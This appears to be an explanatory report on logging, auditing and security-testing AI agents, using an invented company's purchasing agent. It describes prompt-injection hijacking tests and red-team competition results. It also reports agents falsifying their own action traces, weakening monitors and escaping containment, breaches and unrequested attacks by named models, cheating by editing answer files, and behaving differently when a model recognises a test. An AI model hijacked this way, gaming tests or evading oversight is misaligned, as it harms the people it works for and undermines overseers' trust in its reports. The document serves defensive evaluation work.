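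The Kill Switch Act would give CISA 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down. It sets no maximum time for the shutdown itself and requires the accompanying steps, such as notifying users, "as soon as practicable". Unless an order or a later rule set a time, one developer could take a minute and another a day, and both could claim to have complied. On 6 August 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu was still pressing for the bill to pass that year, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill faces the same January deadline as the Stop Rogue AI Act.

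## Recording what agents do

Suppose the glove supplier invoices the company for 500 boxes, but Dana remembers asking the buying agent for 50. The agent may have misread her request, a dishonest offer may have hijacked the agent, or the supplier may have made a mistake. The company needs records to find out which happened, and it must keep them for every order because it cannot know in advance which records it will need.

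### What an entry should contain

| Question | Entry for the glove order | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Buying agent, version 2.3, head office copy | The agent's certificate |
| For whom? | Dana | The token |
| Under what permission? | Up to 500 boxes, at most $4,000 | The token |
| Which model did it use? | The model it requested and the dated version that answered | The model provider's reply |
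| What prompted the action? | Dana's request, the stock figure and the text of three offers | The agent's program |
| What did it do? | Ordered 500 boxes for $1,900 | The gateway |
| What resulted? | The supplier accepted the order and gave it a number | The supplier's reply |

Each entry also needs a time and a unique identifier so that staff can match it with entries in other systems. The gateway should record refused orders too, because a run of refusals may be the earliest sign of a hijacking. The text that prompted the action takes up a lot of storage, but it may be the only evidence of hidden instructions, since a dishonest shop can change its offer the next day.

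A system's logs can all reach the security team and still be useless in an investigation. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), this is usually because entries arrive late, lack important details, have unreliable timestamps or survive only as summaries. CISA wrote the guidance for federal civilian agencies but encourages others to use it. The guidance includes a checklist for whether a logging plan works in practice.

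### Making a changed entry visible

Anyone who can edit the log could change 500 boxes to 50. A hash-chained log makes such a change visible. When the logging program adds an entry, it computes a hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy formula can show how the chain works. The formula multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of boxes and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

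| Entry | Boxes | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 says 50 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 500 | 7 × 120 + 500 = 1,340, so 340 | 7 × 120 + 50 = 890 |
| 3 | 80 | 7 × 340 + 80 = 2,460, so 460 | 7 × 890 + 80 = 6,310, so 310 |

At the end of the day, the company sends the last hash, 460, to an outside party such as its auditor. If somebody then changes only the number of boxes in entry 2, the stored hash of 340 no longer matches the hash computed from the contents, 890. A more careful forger would also replace the hashes of entries 2 and 3. The log would then be consistent, but it would end in 310, while the auditor holds 460. Deleting the last entry would also be detectable, because the log would end in 340.

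The toy formula is easy to defeat, because the forger could also change entry 3 to 230 boxes, which brings the last hash back to 460. Nobody knows a practical way to restore the last hash like this with SHA-256. A real hash doesn't reveal the data behind it, so the auditor learns nothing about the orders. Storing a hash also takes almost no space. Public logs of web certificates use a related method.

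A hash protects the log only after it leaves the company. If the company sends one to an outside party every hour and the agent takes two actions a second, a forger can rewrite up to 7,200 recent entries unnoticed. The outside party must also be beyond the control of the company's administrators, or one person could change both the log and the hash that would expose the change.

A hash chain cannot show that the log is complete or true. If nobody recorded an order, the chain has no gap. If the logging program recorded 50 boxes when the agent ordered 500, the chain preserves the wrong number. OpenAI's agents falsified some traces of their own actions in the July incident, and chaining those traces would only have protected the false versions. The gateway should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no access to the log. But the gateway cannot record an order that reaches the supplier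 by another route.

### Comparing two logs of the same action

The system that receives an agent's action can keep its own record of it. For the glove order, that system is the supplier's. For actions inside the company, it may be the mail server, the payroll database or a cloud account. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder advises companies to keep this log out of the agent's reach and to treat the agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim, because agents have weakened their own monitors. The receiving system's log shows what arrived but not why the agent sent it, so the company also needs the agent's record.

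The company reconciles the logs by matching order numbers. Suppose its gateway recorded 900 orders last month, its suppliers recorded 950, and 855 appear in both. The company's log contains 90% of the orders that suppliers recorded. The other 95 may have come from a helper that bypassed the gateway, or the gateway may have failed to log them. The remaining 45 orders in the company's log don't appear in the suppliers' logs. Some may never have reached a supplier, some may be missing from a supplier's log, and some may be false entries.

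The capture-recapture formula for estimating undiscovered agents can also estimate missing entries. It gives a total of 900 × 950 / 855 = 1,000 orders. The two logs together contain 995, so about five orders are probably missing from both. The estimated total is too low if the same fault can stop both logs, such as a network failure that cuts them off from their shared storage, and too high if some entries are false. If all 45 orders that appear only in the company's log were invented, the estimate would fall to 950, the number the suppliers had recorded.

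For actions that leave only one record, such as deleting a file on a laptop, an auditor can perform a known number of them, for example 300, and count how many appear in the log. If all 300 appear, the log probably misses no more than 1% of actions of that kind. The auditor should also check that each entry includes the details an investigator would need, such as the permission and the model version.

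### Common formats

Reconciliation is much easier if different systems use the same names for the same facts. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the data software produces about its own operation, is developing a set of names for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. It also has separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that produced the response. These would help the company notice that its provider had replaced a model, as long as the provider reports the new model's name.

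OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields for each use of a tool, including the tool's name, the values the agent sent and the result. It has no fields for two things an investigator needs, the person who authorised the action and the permission it relied on, so the company has to add those fields.

OpenTelemetry advises software not to record prompts and outputs by default, because they are often sensitive and large. Recording the values sent to a tool and the results it returns is also optional. With the default settings, the company's log would show that the buying agent used the ordering tool, but not how many boxes it ordered or which offers it had read.

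OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are also unfinished. They moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), written for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic. Since field names may still change, Wang advises companies to keep to one version and test it with their own tools. The conventions let an agent pass an identifier to a tool server over the Model Context Protocol, so that both can log the same action under it, but only where developers have built this into their software.

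NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), reports repeated complaints about a shortage of standards. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies. Attendees were unsure what to monitor, how to monitor it and what to do about anomalies. They also described logs scattered across many machines. When agents run on several machines, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant, so the order of events may be uncertain.

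Rao and colleagues also report that agent identifiers are not yet mature and that companies cannot see which AI services their employees use through personal accounts. Their report collects opinions and published arguments, so it is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how many organisations have each problem.

### Reasoning records and replays

Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on incident management asked for "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of the model's reasoning steps, which ordinary logs don't contain. According to ExecutiveGov, conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection or a change in how a model behaves. In an abstract in the workshop programme (NIST, 2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the agent-security vendor Zenity argues that the usual phases of incident response still apply to agents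 but that each has a weak point. In detection, the weak point is that the signs of trouble move into the model's reasoning.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. In the glove case, the chain of thought might show that the model read a sentence in an offer as an order from Dana. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats chains of thought as evidence of what caused an incident and recommends what developers and deployers should keep for investigators.

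The agent's written reasoning doesn't always match what determined its action, and some providers give customers only a summary of that reasoning. An investigator should therefore check the text against the offers the agent received and the supplier's log. One of the papers Rao and colleagues reviewed found early signs that monitoring chains of thought works, but called for more research on how to do it.

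The workshop report, which MeriTalk identifies as NIST Internal Report 8621, also describes how hard it is to reproduce an incident when a model may respond differently to the same input. If the buying agent turned 50 boxes into 500 in one run out of 50, the company would have a 67% chance of seeing no error in 20 replays, and would need 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A replay also needs the same model version, instructions, input and replies from other systems, so the log has to contain them or point to stored copies. If the provider has withdrawn that model version, the company cannot run the replay. A replay that reproduces the mistake shows that the agent can make it under those conditions, but doesn't prove that it did so in the original run.

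ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records, and that participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. NIST is considering changes to SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. MeriTalk reports that new material could cover provenance, forensic evidence and events in a model's life cycle.

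### How long to keep logs

In several of the 2026 incidents, most or all of a typical 90-day retention period had passed before anyone noticed the action or notified the victim. The table uses delays that the Mitiga co-founder gives in TechRadar and counts six months as 180 days.

| Case | Delay | Time left in a 90-day log | Time left in a six-month log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected | 72 days | 18 days | 108 days |
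| OpenAI notified Australia of its agents' breach | 84 days | 6 days | 96 days |
| Google confirmed that Gemini had breached three companies | About four months | None | About two months |

A company has to keep logs for longer than it takes to learn of a breach. Suppose it learns of a breach after 120 days, takes 14 days to find and copy the relevant logs, and needs entries from the 30 days before the breach to see how the agent got in. It must then keep logs for at least 164 days. It should also suspend automatic deletion as soon as it receives notice of a breach.

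Under CISA's baseline, federal agencies keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to Help Net Security. That would have covered all three cases, but three disclosed cases are a weak basis for setting a limit. They are probably biased towards short delays, because they exclude incidents that nobody has noticed yet. A year is a sensible minimum for logs of payments, deletions and permission changes, while logs of routine price lookups can expire earlier.

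### Privacy, storage and secrets

Recording the model's full input at every step uses far more storage than necessary, because the agent usually resends the whole conversation so far each time it calls the model. If a task has 100 steps and each adds 2 kilobytes of text, the new text totals 200 kilobytes, but recording the full conversation at every step takes about 10 megabytes, roughly 50 times as much. If the company's 180 agents each did 20 such tasks a day, the logs would grow by about 13 terabytes a year, compared with about 260 gigabytes if the company stored each piece of text only once.

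A company can also move older entries to cheaper, slower storage. Help Net Security reports that CISA warns against using a security-analysis platform as the only permanent store, because this becomes expensive and the platform may discard details as it processes entries. The company should therefore keep the originals elsewhere. Some of the attendees told Rao and colleagues that cost can lead companies to record less or nothing.

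Full logs are also a privacy risk because they may contain customers' addresses and employees' messages. Removing names is not always enough, because the times and details of an agent's activity can still identify its user. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that companies cannot legally share personal data in activity logs without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. A supplier may therefore be unable to hand over the records a company needs for reconciliation. The two companies could instead exchange only order numbers, times and quantities, which are enough to match entries.

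Logs may also contain passwords and API keys, because an agent can read a key from a file and include it in a prompt. The logging program should remove such secrets before it writes the entry. But filters miss secrets in unfamiliar formats, so the company also has to restrict access to the log and replace any key it finds there.

Deleting personal data or a secret from a hash-chained log would break the chain. The company can avoid this by storing the sensitive text separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems that handle such data, and putting only the text's hash in the log. It can then delete the text without changing the chain. Someone could still guess a short text, such as a phone number, and check whether its hash matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the text.

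## Testing how an agent behaves

Logs record what the buying agent has done, but the company also needs to know how it would respond to a dishonest offer or an order it cannot fill. A requirement such as "the agent stays within its approved limits" is too vague to test because it does not specify which limits matter, under what circumstances, or how many lapses are too many.

### From a requirement to a measurement

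The company can make the requirement measurable by settling five things before the test begins.

| What to settle | A possible choice for the buying agent |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The share of attacks after which the agent submits an order outside its limits |
| Tasks | 60 shopping tasks modelled on last quarter's orders, each with five offers |
| Attacker | A seller who writes one of the five offers, knows the name of the ordering tool and may try 25 times |
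| Scoring rule | The gateway's log shows an order to an unapproved seller or above the spending limit |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for each kind of breach |

The scoring rule also has to cover orders that the gateway refuses. Suppose the agent submits a forbidden order in 30 of 600 attacks and the gateway refuses 29 of them. The agent failed in 5% of the attacks, but the system failed in 0.2%. The company needs both figures, because the higher one is how often the system would fail if the gateway stopped refusing forbidden orders.

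The company should also measure how much useful work the agent does, since an agent that refuses every order can't be hijacked but accomplishes nothing. AgentDojo, an open-source hijacking test from ETH Zurich, measures both how well an agent does its legitimate tasks and how well it resists attacks, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*.

### NIST's hijacking exercise

In January 2025, NIST's AI centre (CAISI) published an exercise that used AgentDojo. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank. The agent receives a legitimate task and some simulated tools, but the data it reads contains an instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

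The agents in the exercise used an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST's staff and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although they were not designed for them.

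The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% measures only how well it resisted already known attacks. A company that used that figure to estimate the risk from an attacker who had studied the model would have underestimated the risk by a factor of seven.

CAISI also compared five malicious tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely by task. Attacks seldom got the agent to steal the files but often got it to run a malicious script, which can give an attacker control of the user's computer. Because the average gives running the script the same weight as sending the harmless email, an operator can learn little from it about the likely damage.

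### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. When CAISI repeated each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Testing each attack only once therefore understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

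$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 72% after 25 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.5%, it is about 12% after 25 attempts and 39% after 100.

The formula can badly overstate the risk when some attacks never work. If every attack in NIST's exercise had been 57% likely to succeed on each attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. Only 80% did, so some attacks must have had little or no chance of working, however often the testers repeated them.

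The average failure rate for a single attempt doesn't show how often an attacker will succeed with repeated attempts. If an agent has a 5% chance of failing per attempt in each of 20 scenarios, an attacker who makes 25 attempts at each will succeed at least once in about 72% of the scenarios. If the agent always fails in one scenario and never fails in the other 19, the average for a single attempt is also 5%, but the attacker will still succeed in only 5% of the scenarios after 25 attempts. Testers should therefore repeat the attempts and report each scenario separately, instead of using an average to estimate the effect of repeated attempts.

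### Public competitions

A public competition can produce more attacks than a few specialists could write. In March and April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack agents built on 22 models, for prizes totalling $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in data had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

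The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per target behaviour, the attacks worked for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they worked for nearly all behaviours on most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, and a beginner would do worse.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that covered only attacks hidden in data. The attacker controlled part of one item the agent would read, such as an email. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to cause. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took that action and hid it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against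 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors, so an operator choosing a model today would need newer figures.

Even the 0.5% offers limited reassurance, because participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and for every model the number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. The correlation between capability and resistance to attack was weak and could have arisen by chance.

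The rates are also lower because an attempt counts only if the agent's reply hides the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those passed the check on the reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, about a quarter of the attempts with a harmful action passed, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of all attempts. A company that wants to prevent every forbidden order, hidden or not, would need these higher rates, which count all harmful actions.

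Another scoring choice, the denominator, changes the overall success rate by a factor of four. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2%, but dividing by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. Both rates are valid, but if two vendors used different denominators, equally secure products would appear very different.

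The competition also shows why old attacks make a weak test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models in the competition. For safety reasons, the organisers published only 95 attacks, all against the open model Qwen, and left out any that had worked on a closed model. An operator who tried the published attacks on one of the closed models from the competition would therefore get a score near zero.

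Gray Swan has continued the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection, lists further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, with scenarios that include data theft and unintended payments. It also describes a three-week public contest against agents as companies sell or use them, so the results should better reflect ordinary deployments.

### How many trials are enough

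Passing a small test without a failure is weak evidence that failures are rare. If an agent resists all of $n$ independent attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about $3/n$. For the auditor's 300 forged credentials, that limit is 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the agent fails one trial, the company would need about 47,000 trials in total.

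At two minutes per trial, a company could run 30,000 trials in 1,000 hours, or in 50 hours with 20 copies of the agent running in parallel. Finding 30,000 attacks that differ in any important way is much harder, and repeating a few attacks many times does not help much.

Suppose the company runs 30 scenarios 100 times each. The agent fails every time in three scenarios and never in the others, so the failure rate is 10%. If the company treats the 3,000 trials as independent, it gets a 95% interval of about 9% to 11%. But within each scenario, every repetition gave the same result as the first, so the test has only 30 independent observations, and the 95% interval for the failure rate across scenarios of this kind is about 2% to 27%.

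The same caution applies to published intervals. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% against agents that use tools, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would be appropriate for about 90,000 independent attempts, but at most 18 scenarios involved such agents, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. A new set of scenarios could easily produce a rate outside the interval.

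In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends using a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that can separate differences between AI models from differences in question difficulty. This method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST demonstrates it with 22 AI models on three sets of test questions. An agent's failures in repeated scenarios have a similar structure, although the agent's tools and surroundings add further variation.

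### When the procedure decides the result

A test of an agent always includes the software around the model, called a harness. The harness passes information to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and determines how much of the earlier work the model can still see. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model can see.

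The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others, because all of them run in the same standard harness. The higher score may be more relevant to a customer whose product includes OpenAI's features. Neither a model's published score nor a result from another company's harness can replace a test of the buying agent as the company runs it.

Cheating can affect a result even more. METR, the research organisation that helped review the Hugging Face incident, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives estimates of about 11, 71 and over 270 hours, depending on which of three rules is used to score runs in which the model cheated. METR says the figures are not robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model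 capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Suppose the buying agent passes 60 of 100 tests without cheating, fails 20, and passes the other 20 by editing the file that holds the expected answers. Its score is 60% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 75% if the tester leaves those runs out. In a test of whether the agent stays within its limits, these 20 runs matter most, because editing the file is a breach.

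### Breaches without an attacker

An agent can exceed its limits without being hijacked, and a hijacking test will not reveal this. NIST's request for information on agent security, in the Federal Register (2026), covers both risks. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported how often two OpenAI models attacked targets outside their assigned task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

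The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra on simulated targets, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. The rates therefore describe what the model tends to do under few restrictions, and users of the released product should see fewer completed attacks. The newer model's much worse results are still a reason for concern.

The strength of that comparison depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, for example, 29.2% would mean 14 attacks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 44%, and 6.3% would mean 3 attacks, with an interval of about 1% to 17%. In the institute's July test, agents took unauthorised actions in 8% of runs, but that test used a different task with real internet access, so its rate cannot be compared directly with these two.

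An operator can build a milder version of such a test. The company could ask the buying agent for 500 boxes of gloves when every approved supplier has sold out, and record whether it reports the problem, orders from an unapproved seller or tries to change the supplier list. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists evaluations that suggest other behaviours to test for, such as bypassing an explicit refusal, hiding an obstacle from the user or carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents.

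### Why a good result may not last

A model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Suppose the buying agent recognises 40% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but breaks a rule in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real. The tests will show a failure rate of 3%.

A test can also make an agent look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them. But the company deploying the agent can't tell whether a score is too high or too low without comparing the test with actual work. OpenAI adds that newer models are better at spotting inconsistent data and artificial obstacles, so they may recognize a test as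 artificial when earlier models did not. The company can make its tests more realistic by building them from its own past orders, with their usual typing errors and missing fields.

A model may also have seen the test during training. AgentDojo's tasks are public, so a developer can train on them, even by accident. The model will then score better on AgentDojo than it would against a new attack. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme begins with models that process images and text, so it does not yet solve the problem for agents.

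Tests in simulated environments can overstate or understate an agent's vulnerability to attack. The attackers that Dziemian and colleagues describe knew more than a real attacker usually would, which raises the success rate. But they could not adapt their attack over several exchanges, as a dishonest seller could over a week of messages. Another AI model simulated the responses of some tools, and these may be tidier than the output of a supplier's old ordering system.

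An update to the model, its instructions or its tools can make a test result out of date. Rerunning a short test after each update will catch a collapse in performance but can easily miss a moderate decline. The company would need about 770 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%.

### NIST's draft practices for automated benchmarks

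CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the first public draft of a NIST guideline, AI 800-2, on how to run automated benchmarks. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software runs and scores. The draft covers both language models and agents, and is mainly for technical staff at developers, organisations that deploy AI and outside evaluators. It was open for comment from January to 31 March 2026.

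The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, in that order. For the buying agent, the company would first decide that it wants to know about forbidden orders, then look for a benchmark. It might find that AgentDojo's banking tasks are the closest match and that it has to write purchasing tasks itself. It would record the model version and harness during the test and report them with the score and its uncertainty.

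CAISI calls the practices preliminary and says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Benchmarks suit organisations with little time or expertise, and evaluators can use them to give two models the same test. Their main weakness showed in NIST's own hijacking exercise, where the model looked far safer against a fixed set of attacks than against new ones. Attacks written for each model are more realistic, but the result depends on who writes them and how long they try, so another laboratory could get a different figure for the same agent.

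Agents also need checks that are unnecessary when testing a model on a set of questions. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published its own practices for automated evaluations in July, but they do not cover agents or adversarial testing. It says that many of the practices apply to agents, but that evaluators must also consider an agent's reliability, the design of its harness and the settings of its test environment. It refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents on these topics.

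Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is also about reliability. An agent can have a high average score and still be unreliable. If the buying agent handles a routine order correctly 90% of the time, it has only a 35% chance of handling ten in a row correctly. A manager who hears "90%" may not expect that, so the company should report both the average and how much results vary between identical runs.

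### What an independent assessor needs

Outside evaluators can count how often a model breaks a rule, but they cannot check whether its developer trained it on similar tests or whether an earlier version behaved worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often have too little access, information and time for rigorous work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not say what that means.

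In October 2026, METR proposed that assessors running experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, including training code and simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

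Access during development matters because problems can arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier. Apollo sells monitoring software and works as an assessor, so it benefits from demand for deeper access. But OpenAI's agents did attack during an internal evaluation, so a test of the finished product would have come too late.

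Anthropic and OpenAI have since let assessors work inside their companies on different terms. The table draws on Reuters, Mother Jones and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms of OpenAI's November agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | A team of six works there for four months with selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
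| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak with and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

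OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment at the company will be narrower than METR's proposal. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concludes that the arrangement is not truly independent. Developers also choose their assessors, which Reuters reports is a concern among experts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but developers would still choose whom to invite.

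An assessor who sees more confidential material may reach a better conclusion, but one that outsiders are less able to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but redacted nothing.

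GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to assessors and to the public. Neither change would supply a missing test method, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants government purchasers to require evidence of which limits a tester checked, how, and with what uncertainty. This evidence would also be useful to private operators if the tester could publish enough detail.

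### What an ordinary operator can test

| Test | Can the invented company run it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Yes, with one engineer and paid access to the model | How a model handles known attacks in AgentDojo's simulated settings |
| Hijacking test of the company's own agent | Yes, on a copy with test accounts and new attacks | How the agent, its tools and the gateway work together |
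| Orders that the agent cannot fill within its limits | Yes, in the same test environment | Whether it breaks a rule without an attacker |
| Public competition | No, but it can read the results or hire specialists for a smaller exercise | What many skilled attackers can find |
| Astra test with safety filters off | No, because it needs the developer's cooperation | What the model tends to do without some of its safeguards |
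| Assessment inside the developer | No, but it can request the report and check what the assessor could see | How the developer trains, tests and monitors the model |

AgentDojo is the easiest test to start with. Inspect Evals gives the commands for installing it and running it on a chosen model. AgentDojo can help the company compare two models before buying one, but it does not test the buying agent's own instructions, permissions or gateway.

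The company could begin with 30 purchasing tasks and ten attempts at each. At three minutes per attempt, the 300 attempts would take 90 minutes with ten copies of the agent running in parallel. Writing the attacks takes longer. A colleague from another team or a hired specialist should write some of them, because the staff who built the agent may overlook the weaknesses they left in it.

The test copy should have no working credentials, no real money and no route to the internet except a monitored connection to its model provider. Before testing the agent, the company should check from inside the test environment that forbidden connections are blocked, because OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July.

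## How a measurement becomes an accepted method

Suppose the invented company finds that 10% of hijacking attempts against its buying agent succeed, while another laboratory reports 25% for a rival's agent. The glove supplier, which takes orders from both agents, can't tell from these figures which is safer if each laboratory chose its own tasks, attacks and scoring rule. Even if both laboratories followed the same written procedure, the supplier would need to know how much their results usually differ when they test the same agent.

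### From shared terms to a published method

Work on a new test method usually starts with vocabulary, because people who use one word for two things end up comparing unrelated results. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) gives an example. Critics of face recognition often cited two studies that had found poor accuracy on black women, but those studies tested software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, not software that recognised a particular face.

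The next step is to define the quantity to be measured. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they choose any tasks, and to measure its components separately. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent test by the same network of government institutes in which two models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which analysed the Farsi results, suspected that the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Without a separate measure of competence, a method that counts resisted attacks would score an incompetent agent as safe.

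Laboratories then need something to practise on. In chemistry they use a reference material, a sample whose composition is already well established. NIST, for example, sells jars of peanut butter so that food laboratories can check their instruments. For agents, the equivalent is a shared set of tasks, which could include a dummy agent that obeys exactly 20 of 100 attacks. A laboratory that reported 12% for the dummy would know that its set-up was faulty.

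Reference tasks contain mistakes too, which is one reason to run a pilot. In the cybersecurity part of the network's exercise, the instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". According to Seah and colleagues, this directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Once such faults have been found in a pilot and fixed, several laboratories apply the method to the same agent and compare results. The standards body publishes a draft, collects comments and revises it. If a revision changes what the laboratories do, they should repeat the comparison.

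The steps often overlap. CAISI released its AI 800-2 draft for comment while noting that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

### How far apart two laboratories can be

ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory tests the same thing several times within a short period, with the same method, staff and equipment. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories, each with its own staff and equipment, apply the same method to the same thing.

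In the following invented study, five laboratories each test the same version of the buying agent twice with the same written method. Each figure is the percentage of attacks that succeed.

| Laboratory | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
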